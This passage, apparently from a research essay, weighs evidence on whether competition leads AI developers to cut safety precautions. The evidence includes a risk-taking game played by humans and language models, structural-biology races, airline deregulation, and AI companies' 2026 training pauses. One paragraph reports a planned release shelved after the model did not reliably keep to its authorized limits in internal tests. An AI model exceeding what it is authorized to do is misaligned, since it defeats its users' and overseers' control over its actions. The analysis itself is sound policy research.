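Choosing the Unsafe option moves a player forward, so the players in front include many habitual risk-takers. This could hide a real tendency for others to take risks when they fall behind, or there may be little such tendency. The experiment gives only modest support to the idea, from Stafford and colleagues' model, that a laggard takes risks to catch up.

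Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much of the risk-taking came from competition. Some people may have chosen Unsafe simply because it paid more in each round. Separating the two motives would require a second group that played for the same money against a fixed target. A winner's private loss of a few pounds is also very different from a disaster that harms everyone.

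### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to seven language models and compared their play with the human data. The table covers six of them. (The seventh, another Gemini model, played Unsafe about as often as the other two.)

| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds | Best predictor of an Unsafe choice |
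|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | Distance ahead or behind |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | Rival's last choice |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | Risk cap |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | None stands out |
| Humans | 56% | Rival's last choice |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% | Risk cap |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% | Risk cap |

Claude Opus 5 almost always played Unsafe when the cap was low and almost never when it was high. GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, but about half of its games didn't fit any common pattern of play. A model can therefore match people's overall rate of risk-taking without responding to rivals the way people do.

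Adding competitors had no consistent effect. GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 16 percent of the time with three players, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five. The 2013 model usually predicts more danger as the number of competitors grows, but these results are a poor test of it because the payoffs in each round also changed with the number of players.

Small changes to the prompt often mattered more than the state of the race. When Pham and colleagues described a company's executive as very willing to take risks instead of very cautious, Unsafe play rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. In a test of whether it understood the game, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older and smaller model, recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the effect of a move only 22 percent of the time. The newer models might do better, but the study didn't give them this test.

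These results would matter if companies let AI agents decide how much testing to do, but they are weak evidence about what human executives do now.

### Scientists racing to publish

Better evidence comes from structural biology, where careers depend on finishing first. Researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and the first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit. They deposit their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which scores every structure by how well it fits the experimental data. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used these scores to test whether competition lowers quality.

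They first estimated how important each structure would have looked before anyone started work on it, by predicting its later citations from facts such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it. They then compared structures at the 90th percentile of estimated importance with structures at the 10th.

| Outcome | Important structures compared with unimportant ones |
|---|---|
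| Chance that several teams were racing | About 4 percentage points higher, from a base of 6% |
| Time to completion | About two and a half months shorter, from a base of 1.8 years |
| Quality | 0.7 standard deviations lower |

Hill and Stein tested whether structures of important proteins were lower in quality because those proteins are harder to work out. Accounting for each protein's size and complexity reduced the difference in quality by only about a tenth. They also compared university and industry scientists with structural-genomics consortia, publicly funded groups whose mission is to cover a wide range of proteins. The consortia have less reason to race because they publish only about 20 percent of their structures in journals, compared with more than 80 percent for other scientists. If difficulty explained the lower quality, quality should fall just as steeply with importance in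 both groups, but it fell more steeply among the university and industry scientists.

The data also help to separate response from selection. Careless scientists might be drawn to famous proteins, which would lower quality even if nobody reacted to a rival. When Hill and Stein compared structures from the same laboratory head, however, about three-quarters of the difference in quality remained. The same people did worse work on the projects where they faced more competition. (The difference in speed shrank and was no longer statistically significant.)

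In a survey experiment, Hill and Stein asked researchers in several fields about projects and randomly varied how much competition they would face. Researchers who expected more competition said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks. Their answers may differ from what they would actually do, but because competition was assigned at random, differences between projects can't explain the result.

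This is the strongest evidence here that competition reduces care, but the scientists lowered quality only moderately. Later teams recovered most of the loss by repeating the work, at an estimated cost of $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since 1971. If an AI developer caused a catastrophe, there might be nobody left to repeat the work. That makes cutting precautions more harmful to society, but it also gives an AI developer a reason for caution that a structural biologist doesn't have.

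### Why airlines became safer under competition

In 1978 the United States began letting airlines set their own fares and choose their own routes. Many people feared the resulting competition would make flying more dangerous. Rose (1987), in *Financial Influences on Airline Safety*, found no decline in safety after the change, and weak evidence that accident rates had fallen faster than the earlier trend.

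Competition still had some effect on airline safety. In a 1990 study, Rose found that less profitable airlines, particularly the smaller ones, had more accidents. Financial pressure can therefore make an airline less safe even while the industry as a whole gets safer.

The Cato Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, pointed out at the time that deregulation applied only to fares and market entry. The federal government kept its safety standards. An airline could undercut its rivals' fares, but it couldn't legally save money by skipping required maintenance. In race-model terms, the government set a minimum value of s for every competitor and let them compete on everything else.

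Airlines also learn a lot from failures. A crash is hard to hide, and investigators can usually find out what went wrong. Carl Macrae, who studies safety investigations, traces the first independent inquiry into an air crash to 1912, and Britain set up a permanent investigation body three years later. The industry no longer has to wait for a crash to learn what is unsafe. *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety* (University of North Dakota, 2025) describes how anyone who works in aviation can report a problem anonymously and without punishment, and how analysts pool the reports to look for warning signs. A passenger's risk of dying on a U.S. airline is now less than 1 in 98 million.

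AI developers face much weaker pressure to take precautions than airlines do. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue that many AI companies reveal too little about their safety measures and testing for outsiders to check their claims or decide who is liable for harm. A company that shortens its tests may suffer no visible consequence for years, and a single failure might then be very large. Airlines also have less to gain from rushing, because they earn money from each flight and get no permanent advantage by finishing one first.

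Aviation shows that competition doesn't have to reduce safety, but it is much weaker evidence that safety would hold up in an industry that has no legal minimum safety standards and learns little from small failures.

### Signs that AI developers have cut precautions

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to look for dangers in its newest models, down from months. People familiar with the tests blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI said it had made the process more efficient, partly by automating tests.

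A shorter testing period could reflect automation, reduced precautions, or both. A company that automates its tests can finish sooner without checking any less, so a shorter period doesn't prove that it cut precautions. But some dangers take people a long time to find, and automated tests can't replace people who are still learning what to look for. A list of the planned tests that the company dropped, with the reason for each, would be better evidence.

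Company policies have also allowed weaker safeguards in response to rivals. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework let the company adjust its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall danger. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Some commitments in Anthropic's policy now depend on its lead over competitors or on what they do.

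A clause like OpenAI's lets a developer lower its safeguards in response to a less careful rival, but only to a level above that rival's. If two developers both made this promise, they couldn't drive each other down to zero, because the less careful of the two would have no permission to go lower. The danger would come from a third developer that had made no such promise, because the other two could lower their safeguards to just above its level.

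These clauses show that companies expect pressure from less careful rivals and want room to respond. Evidence that a company had responded would require it to invoke its clause after a particular release, or someone to discover that it had weakened a safeguard without saying so.

### The pauses of 2026

Developers also accepted delays in 2026 that would be unexpected in a race to the bottom. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks in August, after a serious safety incident, and had kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. In September, after further incidents, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models until it was confident it had additional safeguards. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported the same month that the company had shelved the October release of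 GPT-6.1 Astra after the model didn't reliably keep to what it was authorized to do in internal tests.

Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. In November it delayed training its next model by six weeks.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* recounts that Dario Amodei of Anthropic called in September for the whole industry to "pace the frontier", which meant slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the U.S. government to back an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing. Critics replied that government intervention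 might mainly protect the profits of the leading companies.

The pauses are good evidence that competition doesn't push precautions all the way to zero, but they are much weaker evidence against the claim that developers respond to competition by cutting precautions. Even in the 2013 model, teams usually stop well short of zero precautions. A company that takes fewer precautions than it would without rivals can still pause work when something goes badly wrong.

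Statements in favor of pacing fit the race models well. In the 2013 model, every team would accept a binding agreement on full safety, including teams that would cut precautions without one. A chief executive who supports a limit on everyone may therefore feel strong competitive pressure. A company's actions while its rivals remain free to continue are better evidence of its restraint than its support for such a limit.

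### Why the companies paused

Several motives could explain the pauses, and they have different implications for the next race.

- **Fear of disaster.** In the race models, developers hold back because a disaster would harm them too. This fits the decision to pause training as well as releases, since a model can cause harm before anyone sells it. It would also explain why companies acted after incidents that made the danger easier to believe in.
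- **Liability.** The August pause followed harm to another company. An organization that has just damaged somebody else's systems has strong legal reasons to stop and investigate, even if its leaders don't expect a catastrophe. If this was the main motive, companies would be slower to pause over dangers that hadn't yet injured anyone who could sue.
- **Politics.** A visible pause may help a company avoid stricter laws or influence the ones that governments write. This motive would favor short pauses with public announcements. Some of the pauses took place inside the company and cost it real research time, which is harder to explain as publicity.
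- **A lead to spend.** A company that is ahead can stop for a few weeks and stay ahead. But OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in August, and they can't both have had a clear lead over the other. Each may have had a lead over everyone else, or each may have lost less because the other had slowed down too.
- **A product that didn't work.** Few customers want an agent that ignores the limits they set. OpenAI might have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra even with no concern about catastrophe, just as a carmaker would hold back a car with faulty steering.

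I think fear of disaster combined with fear of liability is the most likely explanation for the August pauses, because both would lead a company to act soon after an incident. The shelved release is weaker evidence of restraint, since the product explanation fits almost as well. The November delay is harder to attribute to liability, because Amodei said it wasn't a response to a security incident.

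The companies could have had any of these motives and still been responding to their rivals. Fear might have led a company to pause, while competition kept the pause to two weeks. Amodei's proposals hint at this, since he wanted the law to impose a waiting period on every developer that was several times as long as the one Anthropic was trying on its own. Other explanations are possible, but if the response claim is true, we would expect a company to do less alone than it wants required of everyone.

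### How to tell competition from other causes of haste

As Gan's model shows, a developer may hurry for reasons other than competition, so a short testing period doesn't prove that rivals caused the hurry. To isolate the effect of competition, a researcher would need to observe how a developer's precautions change when its rivals change and nothing else does.

If competition causes haste, a pause by one company should lead the others to test their systems for longer. But if a safety incident caused the pause, longer testing might not show the effect of competition, because the incident may also have frightened the others into being more careful whether or not they were racing.

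A delay unrelated to safety would show much more clearly whether competition reduces precautions. For example, a data center fire might set one company back by three months. If its closest rival had planned six weeks of testing and extends this to ten, competition was probably limiting its precautions. If the rival keeps to six weeks, its haste probably has another cause. An unexpected early release by a competitor would allow the opposite test. If a company had planned six weeks of testing but stopped after three because of neither automation nor better results than expected, competition would be the most likely reason.

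Researchers could strengthen the test with a comparison group, as Hill and Stein did. For instance, a company may face less deadline pressure on systems it builds for internal use than on the models it sells. If testing periods shortened only for the models it sells, a general change in testing methods would be a less likely explanation.

Both tests need a log like the one suggested earlier for measuring delays, but it should also record who decided to change each testing plan. Companies rarely publish such records, though an outside evaluator working inside a company could collect them. The company would have to write down its testing plan before the rival's announcement, because otherwise it could claim it had always intended whatever testing period it used.
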